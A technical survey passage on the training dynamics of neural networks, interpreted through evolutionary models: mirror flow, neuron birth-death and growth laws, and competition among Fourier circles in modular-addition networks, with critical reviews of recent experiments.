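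Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, analyse a family of methods that runs from gradient flow to sign descent. For diagonal networks with equal starting values, sign descent halves the exponents in the table of layers, so the speed is proportional to $w^{1/2}$ with two layers and $w^{2/3}$ with three, and approaches proportionality to $w$ only as the number of layers goes to infinity. Gradient flow is also the only method in the family for which weight decay, applied separately from the gradient as in AdamW, fits a mirror flow that varies over time.

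By the same analysis, sign descent should escape from tiny starting weights faster than gradient flow. With a constant slope of −1, a squared weight grows from $10^{-4}$ to 0.25 in 1.96 units of time under gradient flow and 0.49 under sign descent. Starting from $10^{-12}$, it takes 6.56 units under gradient flow but only 0.50 under sign descent.

The experiments in the 2026 paper agree with this prediction but don't isolate the cause. In fine-tuning a pretrained image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. With a larger, tuned learning rate, stochastic gradient descent reached 94%. Tuning reduced the gap to less than two percentage points in four of the five comparisons, so slow learning at a small learning rate could explain much of the difference. Jacobs and colleagues also found fewer and weaker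 directions of downward curvature where Adam ended, which supports their account. However, their theorems cover only diagonal networks, and the experiments used ordinary ones.

### When the geometry stops mattering

In very wide networks, the choice between additive and multiplicative growth may hardly affect the function the network learns. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (Liang and Montúfar, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity. For a broad class of functions $R$, mirror flow learns the same input-output function as gradient flow. The class excludes the exact $R$ of multiplicative weights but includes smooth functions that come arbitrarily close to it.

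This happens because each weight barely moves, even though the loss falls to zero. Any smooth measure of distance is almost constant over such a short range, just as adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 is the same as multiplying it by 1.001. The differences return if $R$ becomes more sharply curved as the network widens. With an ordinary $R$, multiplicative growth can have a distinctive effect on the trained network only if training changes the weights by a large fraction of their size.

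## Neurons: a layer treated as a population

In the very wide networks that Liang and Montúfar studied, each weight barely moves during training. Weights do move in the mean-field limit, which also takes the width to infinity but makes the network's output the average of its neurons' outputs. A single neuron then has so little effect that many neurons must change substantially before the loss falls. Training in this limit can be described as a change in the make-up of a population of neurons.

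### A network as a distribution

The output of a two-layer network with $n$ neurons is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(x, \theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ lists all the weights of neuron $i$, incoming and outgoing, and $\varphi(x,\theta_i)$ is what the neuron contributes for input $x$. Swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so the function the network computes depends only on the distribution $\mu$, which gives the fraction of neurons whose weights lie in any given region.

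With random starting weights, this distribution differs from one network to the next, but the differences shrink as $n$ grows. In the limit, the distribution follows a deterministic equation, although each neuron's starting weights are still random.

Rotskoff, Jelassi and colleagues (2019), in *Global convergence of neuron birth-death dynamics*, expand the loss, which is half the average squared error, into terms for single neurons and terms for pairs. The cost of a neuron with weights $\theta$ is then

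$$V(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x,\theta)\big] + \int \mathrm{E}\big[\varphi(x,\theta)\,\varphi(x,\theta')\big]\,\mu(d\theta'),$$

where $y$ is the target and $\mathrm{E}$ averages over the data. The first term measures how badly the neuron's contribution aligns with the target. The second is its average overlap with the neurons already in the network. Together they equal $\mathrm{E}[\varphi(x,\theta)(f(x)-y)]$, so a neuron is costly if it raises the output where the output is already too high.

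In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) describe $V$ as the derivative of the loss with respect to the distribution. Replacing a small random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the neurons with neurons of type $\theta$ changes the loss by about $\varepsilon(V(\theta) - \bar V)$, where $\bar V$ is the average of $V$ over the neurons.

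If fitness is $-V$, it depends on which neurons are present, much as a weight's growth rate depended on the other weights in the Lotka-Volterra equation. Suppose a network contains two types of neuron, A and B, whose contributions don't overlap. Each has an average squared contribution of 1, and the average product with the target is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. If 90% of the neurons are of type A, $V$ is −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 for A and −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6 for B. B is fitter, even though A matches the target better, because the network has too much of A. When 55% of the neurons are of type A, $V$ is −0.25 for both types, and no change in the proportions can lower the loss.

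### Copying and deleting neurons

Ordinary gradient descent never changes these proportions directly. It moves each neuron through the space of possible weights, down the slope of $V$. Rotskoff and colleagues add a second process:

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(\mu\,\nabla V) \;+\; \alpha\,\mu\,(\bar V - V).$$

The first term on the right is the gradient movement. The second is the replicator equation over neurons, with fitness $-\alpha V$, where $\alpha$ sets the speed of selection.

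To carry this out in a finite network, the algorithm alternates a gradient step of length $\Delta t$ with a round of births and deaths. In each round, it deletes a neuron whose $V$ is above the average $\bar V$, or copies one whose $V$ is below it, with probability $1 - e^{-\alpha |V-\bar V|\Delta t}$. It then deletes or copies neurons at random to restore the original number. With 900 neurons of type A, 100 of type B, $\alpha = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, a round deletes about six A neurons and copies about six B neurons. This adds little computation, since $V$ is the neuron's outgoing weight times a slope that training calculates anyway.

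A second version of the algorithm gives each neuron an explicit multiplier $w_i$ on its output. It updates the multipliers by minimising the loss plus a Kullback-Leibler penalty for changing them, which leads to

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,e^{-\tau V_i'}}{C},$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $C$ keeps the average multiplier at one. This is multiplicative weights with one difference: $V_i'$ is the cost after the update, so the program has to solve the equation by repeated approximation. Using the old costs instead gives the ordinary rule. With $\tau = 1$, the 90% share of type A then falls to about 82%.

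This version copies neurons only in an optional last step, which removes neurons with tiny multipliers and splits those with large ones into several. The multiplicative update never raises the loss, but the splitting step may raise it slightly because it involves chance.

### What selection adds to training

Rotskoff and colleagues prove that under the combined equation the loss $E$ changes at the rate

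$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\int |\nabla V|^2\,d\mu \;-\; \alpha \int (V - \bar V)^2\,d\mu.$$

The first integral is the contribution of gradient movement. The second is the variance of $V$, as in Fisher's theorem, except that the loss, not the mean fitness, improves at this rate. In the example with 90% type A, the variance is 0.044.

Selection also helps keep training from getting stuck. Gradient movement stops as soon as every neuron sits at a point where $V$ is flat, even if $V$ is lower elsewhere. If the starting distribution gives some probability to every region of weight space, any region with below-average $V$ gains share until the advantage disappears. Rotskoff and colleagues prove that if such a population converges, it converges to the lowest possible loss.

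Their introduction makes the stronger claim that the global minimum is the only fixed point. That can't be right without the condition on the starting distribution. If all the neurons are identical and sit at a flat point of $V$, they have no slope to follow and no variance for selection to act on.

A finite network never contains every possible neuron, and its random births and deaths make it deviate from the infinite-width equation by order $n^{-1/2}$. A network with 100 times as many neurons therefore deviates a tenth as much. The deviations grow with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which limits how far faster selection can speed up training. They shrink as training succeeds, because births and deaths become rare when all neurons have nearly the same effect on the loss. Rotskoff and colleagues derive these results for large $n$ and can't rule out growing fluctuations in smaller networks.

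The two experiments are small. In one, the target was a sum of three bell curves and each neuron contributed one bell curve. Copying and deleting neurons made training converge much faster than gradient descent alone. But when all the neurons started near position −2, neither method found the part of the target near position 2 in the time allowed. A third version, which also inserted new neurons drawn from a fixed distribution, converged quickly. In the other experiment, a network with 50 ReLU neurons (units that turn negative sums into zero) learned to imitate one with 10, and copying and deleting again sped up training. Both experiments support the theory's prediction about speed, but neither tested performance on new data or used a deep network.

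### Growth without copying

Chizat (2020), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, shows that gradient descent can contain a growth term of this kind without any copying if a neuron's contribution scales as the square of its weights. A ReLU neuron meets this condition because it contributes $a\max(0, b\cdot x)$, where $a$ is its outgoing weight and $b$ its list of incoming weights, so doubling all of them quadruples the contribution.

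To derive the growth term for one neuron, put $a$ and $b$ into a single list $u$ and write $u = r\theta$, where $r$ is its length and $\theta$ its direction. From here on, $\theta$ always has length one. The neuron contributes $r^2\varphi(x,\theta)$. Let

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\big[\varphi(x,\theta)\,(f(x)-y)\big]$$

be the cost of a neuron of length one, so that this neuron costs $r^2J(\theta)$. Gradient flow moves $u$ down the slope of that cost, with the current errors $f(x)-y$ held fixed when taking the slope. If only the length changes, the slope is $2rJ(\theta)$, and therefore $dr/dt = -2rJ(\theta)$. The squared length $m = r^2$, or mass, changes $2r$ times as fast as $r$, which gives

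$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -4\,m\,J(\theta).$$

The sideways slope is $r\nabla J(\theta)$. A sideways step turns a long neuron less than a short one, by a factor of $1/r$, so the length cancels and

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla J(\theta).$$

Each neuron's mass therefore grows at the rate $-4J(\theta)$, which doesn't depend on its size. This is the same law as for squared weights, except that it applies to a whole neuron instead of a single weight. Each neuron's share of the total mass follows the replicator equation with fitness $-4J(\theta)$.

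The result doesn't require infinite width. It holds for each neuron in a finite two-layer network, and finite steps preserve the multiplicative form. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the mass by

$$(1 - 2\eta J)^2 + \eta^2 |\nabla J|^2,$$

which again depends on the neuron's direction but not on its size. (If the output is an average over $n$ neurons, the learning rate has to be $n$ times larger.)

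Gradient descent has a growth term only when we weight neurons by mass, which turns part of their movement into growth. If we count neurons instead, each one stays at $1/n$ of the network and all the change is movement. The law can still be wrong about a network, because we calculate $J$ from the neuron's direction and the network's current errors, not afterwards from the observed change. For example, it fails if training changes only the outgoing weights, because each weight then changes at a speed that doesn't depend on its own size.

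### Influence and computation

Gradient descent thus changes how much influence a neuron has, by changing its mass, and what it computes, by changing its direction.

Consider a neuron with one incoming weight $b$ and one outgoing weight $a$, both non-negative, and inputs that are always positive. It contributes $abx$. Suppose that the average product of input and error is −1, meaning that the output is too low. Gradient flow then raises $a$ at the rate $b$ and $b$ at the rate $a$. How much of the resulting fall in loss comes from growth depends on the balance between the two weights:

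| $a$ | $b$ | Mass | Growth rate of mass | Fall in loss from growth | Fall in loss from turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The neuron in the first row contributes nothing to the output. It can't become useful by growing, but gradient descent raises $a$, which turns it towards a more useful direction. In the last row, the neuron already has the best available direction, so all the improvement comes from growth. With several inputs, turning also changes which patterns the neuron responds to.

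If shares are based on mass, growth supplies the selection term of the Price equation and turning supplies the transmission term. Growth alone can only redistribute influence among the directions present at the start. *On propagation of chaos for the Fisher-Rao gradient flow* (Lazić, Liu and Majka, 2026) gives this as the main drawback of the pure growth equation and suggests running gradient movement first to explore.

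Turning also speeds up the final stage of training. Rotskoff and colleagues analyse a simpler problem in which neurons don't affect one another's losses and a single set of weights is best. With selection alone, the gap between the average loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. With movement as well, the gap eventually shrinks exponentially.

### A heavier neuron and two copies

Growing a neuron can have exactly the same effect on the output as copying it. Two identical ReLU neurons of length $r$ contribute as much as one neuron of length $\sqrt2\,r$ with the same direction. The pair and the longer neuron also stay equivalent under gradient descent. The copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the longer neuron turns at the same speed and grows by the same factor as each copy.

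Deleting a neuron is permanent unless another copy survives, whereas a neuron that has shrunk to a millionth of its mass keeps its direction and can grow again if the errors change. Two copies can also diverge if something treats them differently. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, would soon make them diverge. A neuron that grows instead of being copied still has only one direction at a time, so its growth doesn't produce separate neurons that could later vary.

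The fitnesses differ too. Rotskoff and colleagues use the neuron's whole cost, $r^2J(\theta)$, to decide whether to copy it, so among neurons with the same favourable direction, the largest are the most likely to be copied. In Chizat's equation, neurons with the same direction grow at the same percentage rate, whatever their size. Applying Rotskoff's algorithm to a ReLU network therefore adds a second, size-dependent form of selection to the growth that gradient descent already produces.

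### How many neurons the theory needs

The growth law for one neuron is exact, but the theorems about where training ends up apply only with far more neurons. Chizat proves that training reaches the lowest loss if the starting neurons cover the possible directions densely enough, growth is fast compared with turning, and the best solution meets several technical conditions. The required number of neurons rises exponentially with the number of weights per neuron. If covering one dimension takes 10 neurons, covering 20 takes about $10^{20}$. Chizat acknowledges that these global bounds are not useful for neural networks, which usually have many inputs.

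Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, study the combined growth and movement equation for infinitely wide ReLU networks. They prove that training that starts close enough to a solution converges to it at a polynomial rate or faster. Proving convergence in this setting, even without a rate, had been an open problem.

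Other work bounds the gap between a finite network and the infinite one. Older bounds grow exponentially with training time because they allow for every small deviation to keep growing. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, avoid the exponential growth for targets that a few "teacher" neurons can produce. Under stability conditions on the neurons, the number needed to keep the gap small grows only as a power of the input dimension and the training time.

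*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) gives a bound that holds for all times if the infinite network's loss falls quickly enough, roughly faster than $1/t^2$. The amplification of a neuron's deviation is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, so it shrinks as the loss falls. The squared gap between the two networks' outputs shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ if the loss falls as $1/t^3$, and at least as fast as $1/n$ if the loss falls as $1/t^6$ or faster. In the paper's synthetic experiments, the loss often fell fast enough when the target was sufficiently smooth.

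This guarantee covers the output, not the individual neurons. Having only finitely many neurons gives them a small, persistent push in directions that hardly affect the output, and little pulls them back. Glasgow and Bruna therefore expect that neurons may drift ever further from their infinite-width counterparts while the outputs stay close. The dropout study by Chizat, Marion and Yesbay shows a similar drift between two training methods with the same infinite-width limit. In networks with 5,000 neurons and matched randomness, the paths of individual neurons stayed close at first and separated later.

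The main theorems in both papers by Glasgow and Bruna also assume that every neuron has the same fixed outgoing weight. A neuron's contribution then doesn't scale as the square of its trained weights, so there is no multiplicative growth. Lazić and colleagues study the opposite case, where neurons keep their directions and only their influence changes. They prove that a finite population approaches the growth equation over any fixed period as its size increases, but give no rate. They could not prove the same for copying and deletion in their setting, which includes a penalty that can become infinitely steep.

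### Deeper networks

Part of the growth law holds in deeper ReLU networks. A neuron's mass still changes at −4 times its cost per unit of mass, with the error passed back from later layers in place of $f(x) - y$. But one neuron's outgoing weights are incoming weights for neurons in the next layer, so the same weight counts towards the mass of two neurons. A neuron's fitness also depends on the other layers, not only on the distribution of neurons in its own layer. The convergence proofs don't apply, because they require the loss to be a convex function of that distribution.

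Many language models also use neurons whose contribution doesn't scale as the square of their weights. Some use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, which makes the law approximate. Others use gated neurons, which multiply two incoming signals, so the contribution scales roughly as the cube of the weights. Larger gated neurons grow by a larger percentage than smaller ones with the same direction, as weights do in three-layer diagonal networks. Adam changes the law further in all of these networks, as it does for squared weights.

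## Experiments on competition inside trained networks

The growth laws for weights and neurons come from proofs about simplified networks. A few experiments have looked for competition in trained networks. In some, selection arises during ordinary training, while in others the researchers added or assumed it.

### Circles in a network that adds

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network stores 128 trained values for each number (its embedding), passes the values for the two inputs through two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and picks one of 59 answers. The researchers used ordinary training with Adam and strong weight decay, and added no selection rule.

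Networks trained on this task tend to arrange the numbers in circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $t$ sits at the angle $2\pi k t/59$, so the numbers go round once for $k=1$ and twice for $k=2$. (This "frequency" is unrelated to frequency-dependent fitness.) There are 29 circles, and a random embedding contains a little of each. Ding and colleagues treat the circles as species and measure each one's size by its signal, the squared magnitude of that frequency in the embedding. The signals start out roughly equal, but by the end of training all but three to five have shrunk almost to nothing.

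The researchers tested what determines whether a circle survives by fixing an embedding and varying the other starting weights and the choice of training data. Over 10 embeddings with 50 runs each, a circle's starting signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the fraction of runs in which it survived. They also enlarged or shrank the starting signal of a single circle. That circle survived nearly every time when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely when it was far below. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the starting signal itself affects survival.

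Circles whose signals shrank least in the first four steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both the starting signal and its change over those steps separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, a rule that always predicts death is right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore informative only if its data contained similar numbers of survivors and losers, and Ding and colleagues don't report whether it did.

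### Surviving circles help one another

The network also relies on several of the surviving circles together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network couldn't do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

Extra circles help the network separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Suppose a circle gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/59)$. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. On the circle with $k=1$ its neighbours score 0.994, a margin of only 0.006, but on the circle with $k=8$ they score 0.66. If the network averages the two circles' scores, the best wrong answer gets 0.84. Each circle makes the other more useful because wrong answers that score high on one score lower on the other.

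### Which equation fits the circles

Ding and colleagues tried to describe the circles' growth with an equation modelled on the Lotka-Volterra equations, which squared weights follow in simple linear networks. Their equation fitted the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but when they used it to compute a whole trajectory, errors built up and the calculation became unstable. They attribute the instability to overfitting.

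This is only weak evidence against Lotka-Volterra itself, because the fitted equation was far more flexible. It allowed the product of any two signals to affect a circle's growth, so with 29 circles, each circle's equation had 435 products and 29 linear terms. In a true Lotka-Volterra equation, every term in a circle's growth contains that circle's own signal, which leaves one growth rate and 29 interaction strengths per circle.

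A linear equation worked better:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j + b_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal of circle $i$, and the researchers estimated $\alpha_{ij}$ and $b_i$ from the first 1,000 training steps. The equation reproduced the trajectories well, even with most coefficients set to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients suggest that one circle helps another, and others suggest that one harms another. They are only weak evidence of cause and effect, because all the signals change smoothly together during those steps and several sets of coefficients could fit about equally well.

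Unlike the replicator equation, the linear equation allows a circle with a signal of zero to grow. In one experiment, the researchers removed every circle except one from the starting embedding, and the trained network ended up with four. No replicator or Lotka-Volterra equation without a mutation term allows this, but gradient descent does because its steps are additive rather than multiplicative.

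### A race inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied the same task one neuron at a time. Their main network adds numbers modulo 23 and has a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has one incoming weight for each number and one outgoing weight for each answer. At the start of ordinary training, a neuron's weights are a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. By the end, each neuron has a single frequency, and together the 512 neurons cover all 11. The population here is the set of frequencies inside one neuron.

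For each frequency, let $\alpha$ be its size in the incoming weights, $\beta$ its size in the outgoing weights, and $D$ the misalignment between the two waves (twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase). He and colleagues derive equations for the early stage of training, with $p$ for the number of hours on the clock:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D .$$

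None of these equations contains a term for another frequency or another neuron. With very small starting weights, the network gives almost the same output for every input, so each neuron hardly changes the error that the others respond to. Within a neuron, waves of different frequencies don't interfere because they are orthogonal over the full set of inputs.

A well-aligned frequency grows faster, and a larger one aligns faster. If all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability, as He and colleagues prove. In their equations the winner is just the frequency that grows fastest, although they say the frequencies "compete".

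A simple case shows how completely one frequency can win without harming another. For perfectly aligned waves with $\alpha = \sqrt2\,\beta$, the equations reduce to $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$. Larger frequencies therefore grow by a larger percentage, as gated neurons do. Suppose two frequencies start at 1 and 0.8, in some very small unit, and choose the unit of time so that $2p = 1$:

| Time | Larger frequency | Smaller frequency | Smaller one's share |
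|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 4% |

The smaller frequency's share collapses while its size nearly quintuples. Had the larger one never existed, the third column would be exactly the same.

The theory assumes that neurons square their input, but He and colleagues mostly trained ReLU networks because squaring made training unstable and let a few neurons dominate the output. With ReLU neurons, the frequencies are not quite independent. A neuron's main frequency slightly increases the growth of some of its multiples, even though they compete with it, and this effect falls with the square of the multiple.

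### How a race differs from a competition

In a race, each runner's speed depends only on that runner, whereas in a competition, at least one contestant's growth depends on how large another is. A race can therefore be described with a separate equation for each frequency, as He and colleagues do. A competition needs a term that links the contestants, such as the overlap $C_{ij}$ in the Lotka-Volterra equation, through which one weight can slow another's growth.

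The difference appears when a competitor is removed. In the earlier example of two weights with an overlap of 0.9, the second weight died out, but it would have settled at 0.8 without the first. In the table, removing the larger frequency does not help the smaller one.

In the replicator equation, a slower-growing type loses share whether or not the faster one interferes with it. Researchers who want to show that parts of a network compete therefore have to measure the parts' absolute sizes, and ideally change one part and measure the effect on the rest.

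Most of the evidence on circles fits either a race or a competition. A head start helps in both, so the correlation of 0.85 doesn't distinguish them. The intervention on a single circle's starting signal doesn't either, because its result concerns only that circle's own survival.

The best evidence that circles really do suppress one another comes from an appendix in which Ding and colleagues removed most circles before training. They first trained a network normally and noted which two circles ended up strongest. They then went back to the starting embedding. When they kept only the strongest circle, others came back and the network finished with four. When they kept the strongest two, the network learned the task with just those two and a loss of about $10^{-7}$. The only difference at the start was the second circle, and its presence stopped the others from returning. A plausible reason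 is that the two circles together removed most of the error that would have driven the others to grow. (It also shows that two well-chosen circles can be enough, even though a normally trained network relies on three.)

Not every pair has this effect. With two randomly chosen circles, at least three circles remained at the end. Ding and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated these runs, so the result needs replication.

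Weight decay seems to be the main reason circles disappear. Ding and colleagues found that without it, all the circles survived, but the network failed on new examples. As they increased the decay, fewer circles remained. The gradients of the loss with respect to the embedding became negligible after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, and from then on decay was the main influence on the signals.

He and colleagues describe a similar sequence in networks trained on three quarters of the possible sums. All the frequencies in a neuron grow at first, at different speeds, while the network memorises its training examples. The leading frequency then keeps growing as weight decay removes the others, and accuracy on new sums rises sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay slowly removes what is left.

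Training on this task may therefore start as a race and turn into a competition. Decay shrinks every frequency, and a frequency lasts only if the remaining error keeps pushing it up. Once the leading frequencies have removed most of the error, too little is left to sustain the others. He and colleagues' equations don't cover this later stage, so there is no derivation for the part of training where competition is most likely.

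### Adding a replicator rule to training

Shah and Khan built selection into the training procedure. Their network recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, and has 768 hidden neurons in two layers. Each neuron has a mass that multiplies its weights and starts at 1. Ordinary gradient descent trains the weights, and after each batch a separate rule updates the masses:

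$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \eta_p\,p_i\,(\phi_i - \bar\phi), \qquad \phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right| - \lambda p_i .$$

The fitness $\phi_i$ is the absolute value of the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's mass, minus a small penalty on large masses, and $\bar\phi$ is the average fitness weighted by mass. Because of the absolute value, a neuron gets high fitness if changing its mass would strongly affect the loss in either direction. This rule can therefore enlarge a neuron even when more mass would increase the loss, whereas gradient descent would shrink it.

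After training, Shah and Khan removed the neurons with the smallest masses and measured accuracy on new images. They also tried a version with a mutation term, which pulls every mass towards a common value:

| Neurons removed | Replicator rule | With mutation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 35% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| 63.5% | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| About 67% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

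A third rule, which Shah and Khan call normalized growth, gave exactly the same results as the replicator rule because the two formulas are algebraically identical. Shah and Khan instead take the match as a sign that the replicator rule is already stable.

No neuron went extinct during training, although they describe pruning as extinction. Every mass stayed above 0.6, and they had to choose a cutoff to remove any neurons. Their settings may have made extinction impossible. They limited the selection signal to 0.10 and used a learning rate of 0.0005 for the masses. If the limit applies to $\phi_i - \bar\phi$, a mass can shrink by at most 0.005% per step. Twenty passes through the data take about 9,380 steps, after which even the least fit neuron would have a mass of 0.63. It would need nearly 200 passes to fall to 0.01.

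The accuracies are also weak evidence on whether the masses identify the least useful neurons. Shah and Khan don't compare their method with removing neurons at random or removing those with the smallest weights. In the mutation runs, accuracy rose by two points when they removed more neurons, although they conclude that the rule ranks neurons well and removes the most redundant first. All the results come from a single random seed, so the 0.3-point advantage of mutation at 50% may be due to chance.

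The experiment shows that a network can still learn to recognise digits while a replicator rule adjusts its neurons' masses. Because the researchers supplied the rule, the experiment can't show that ordinary training selects among neurons.

### Training examples as players

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, use selection to analyse a common failure in which a network relies on a misleading clue. They coloured the MNIST digits and trained a network to separate 0–4 from 5–9. In the training images, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green, so colour was a shortcut that usually gave the right answer. Only the digit's shape, the "core" feature, was always reliable.

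Li and colleagues treat the training examples as players in a game. Each example has two strategies, using its gradient to train mainly a subnetwork for shape or mainly one for colour, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss when it is in the current batch. They assume that the two subnetworks already exist and are largely separate, that examples move towards the strategy with the higher payoff, and that examples occasionally switch at random.

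From these assumptions they derive a table of payoffs that depends on how far training has progressed in each subnetwork and on how much the two interfere. Take their simulation's starting values of 0.02 for the core subnetwork and 0.4 for the shortcut subnetwork, and an interference of 0.5. The payoffs, up to a common factor, are then:

| Example's strategy | Update trains core subnetwork | Update trains shortcut subnetwork |
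|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.295 | 0.59 |

Every example does best if all of them follow the core strategy, but an example that follows it alone does badly. If each update uses the whole data set, the core strategy does better than the shortcut only when more than 57% of the examples follow it. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the population ends up with the shortcut in the long run when trained this way. With small random batches, it ends up with the core strategy.

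Small batches help because a few core examples can land in the same batch and do well together. But the theorem assumes that training runs forever and that random switches then become ever rarer, so its result can depend on very unlikely events. With the payoffs above and batches of 128, a small group of core examples can beat the shortcut only if at least 86 of them share a batch. The chance that 86 particular examples out of 60,000 share a batch in a given pass is less than one in $10^{240}$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain what happens in a training run of ordinary length.

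In the experiments, the network learned colour before digit category, which fits the fact that colour accounted for more of the variation in the images (25.4%, compared with 16.6% for digit category). Training on the whole data set at once gave 97.1% accuracy on new images, compared with 98.1% for batches of 128. At the end of training, the examples' gradients were still grouped by colour when the network trained on the whole data set, but were grouped by digit category when it trained on small batches.

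Li and colleagues also looked for the two subnetworks. They froze a trained network and retrained only its last layer, once to report the digit category and once to report the colour, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three were enough to report the digit category, and a different one was enough to report the colour. The two features can therefore be read from different neurons in that layer, but the penalty would favour a small set even if many other neurons carried the same information, and the test doesn't show that the earlier layers are separate.

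They didn't observe any example choosing or switching strategy, but simulated this with an equation they call a replicator flow. The equation leaves out the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of core examples, so a strategy that no example uses can reappear. The experiments support the claim that batch size affects which feature a network uses, but they don't test whether a game among examples is the reason.

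### Multiplicative weights while a network reads

Multiplicative weights can also operate inside a network that has finished training. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences. Each new token (symbol) depends on one of the previous $m$ tokens, picked at random. A fixed table gives the probabilities of the new token given the picked one. How often each position is picked varies from sequence to sequence, so the network has to estimate these frequencies from the sequence itself.

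The population consists of the $m$ positions, and a position's share is the estimated probability that it determines the next token. The estimate starts with equal shares and takes one step of multiplicative weights:

$$\hat\lambda_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta\,m \sum_k \gamma_k(g)\Big).$$

Here $\gamma_k(g)$ is the probability that position $g$ was responsible for token $k$, assuming all positions were equally likely beforehand. Fitness is therefore the exponential factor, which is determined by the evidence in the sequence.

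Suppose two positions each start with a share of 0.5, and the latest token had probability 0.6 given the token one place back and 0.2 given the token two places back. The responsibilities are then 0.75 and 0.25, and a step with $\eta = 1/3$ raises the nearer position's share to 0.583. The exact Bayesian estimate, starting from a uniform prior over the shares, is also 0.583. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the step and the Bayesian estimate agree to first order when the evidence is weak and $\eta = 1/(m+1)$.

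The gap between the single-step estimate and the Bayesian estimate grows with more evidence. After ten such tokens, the single step gives 0.966 and the Bayesian estimate is 0.875. The learning rate should therefore fall as the sequence gets longer.

D'Angelo and Flammarion designed a three-layer transformer that performs this step exactly. The first layer computes the responsibilities. The second averages them over the sequence, which makes the effective learning rate fall as the sequence gets longer. The third turns the averages into shares, which are its attention weights and determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. They also trained transformers from random starting weights with Adam. The trained networks' predictions and attention patterns closely matched the design, and deeper networks performed about as well as several steps of the algorithm.

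Ordinary training thus produced a network that appears to carry out a form of selection, and the network itself computes the shares. But the competitors are positions in the text. The network's weights stay fixed while it reads, so none of its neurons or subnetworks gains or loses share.

### From small networks to large ones

The network that Ding and colleagues trained has about 49,000 parameters, and the one used by Shah and Khan has about half a million, while large language models have many billions. In modular addition, researchers also know from the mathematics what all 29 circles are before training begins, and they can measure, enlarge or remove each one without changing the others. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whose features may overlap and may not exist in any recognisable form at the start.

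Researchers can also repeat the full training of a small network hundreds of times, which would be far too expensive with a leading language model. The correlation of 0.85 is based on 500 runs, and all the experiments in that study took about 45 days on a single graphics processor.

The stages of training may not carry over to large language models either. In the experiments on modular addition, most of the pruning happens after the network has fitted its training examples, when little counteracts weight decay. Developers usually stop training a large language model while its loss is still falling, so its weak features might never go through a long period of pruning like this.

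Small networks are more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. One network in which a circle grows back from zero is enough to show that ordinary training doesn't always obey the replicator equation, and one neuron in which every frequency grows is enough to show that a frequency can lose share without being suppressed. But finding circles that suppress one another in a small network shows only that such competition can happen.

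They also suggest an experiment that would be feasible in a larger model. Researchers could copy a partly trained network, remove one feature from the copy, and continue training both networks on the same data. If the remaining features then grew larger in absolute terms in the copy than in the original, the removed feature had been limiting their growth. If they grew the same amount in both networks, the features had been growing independently.

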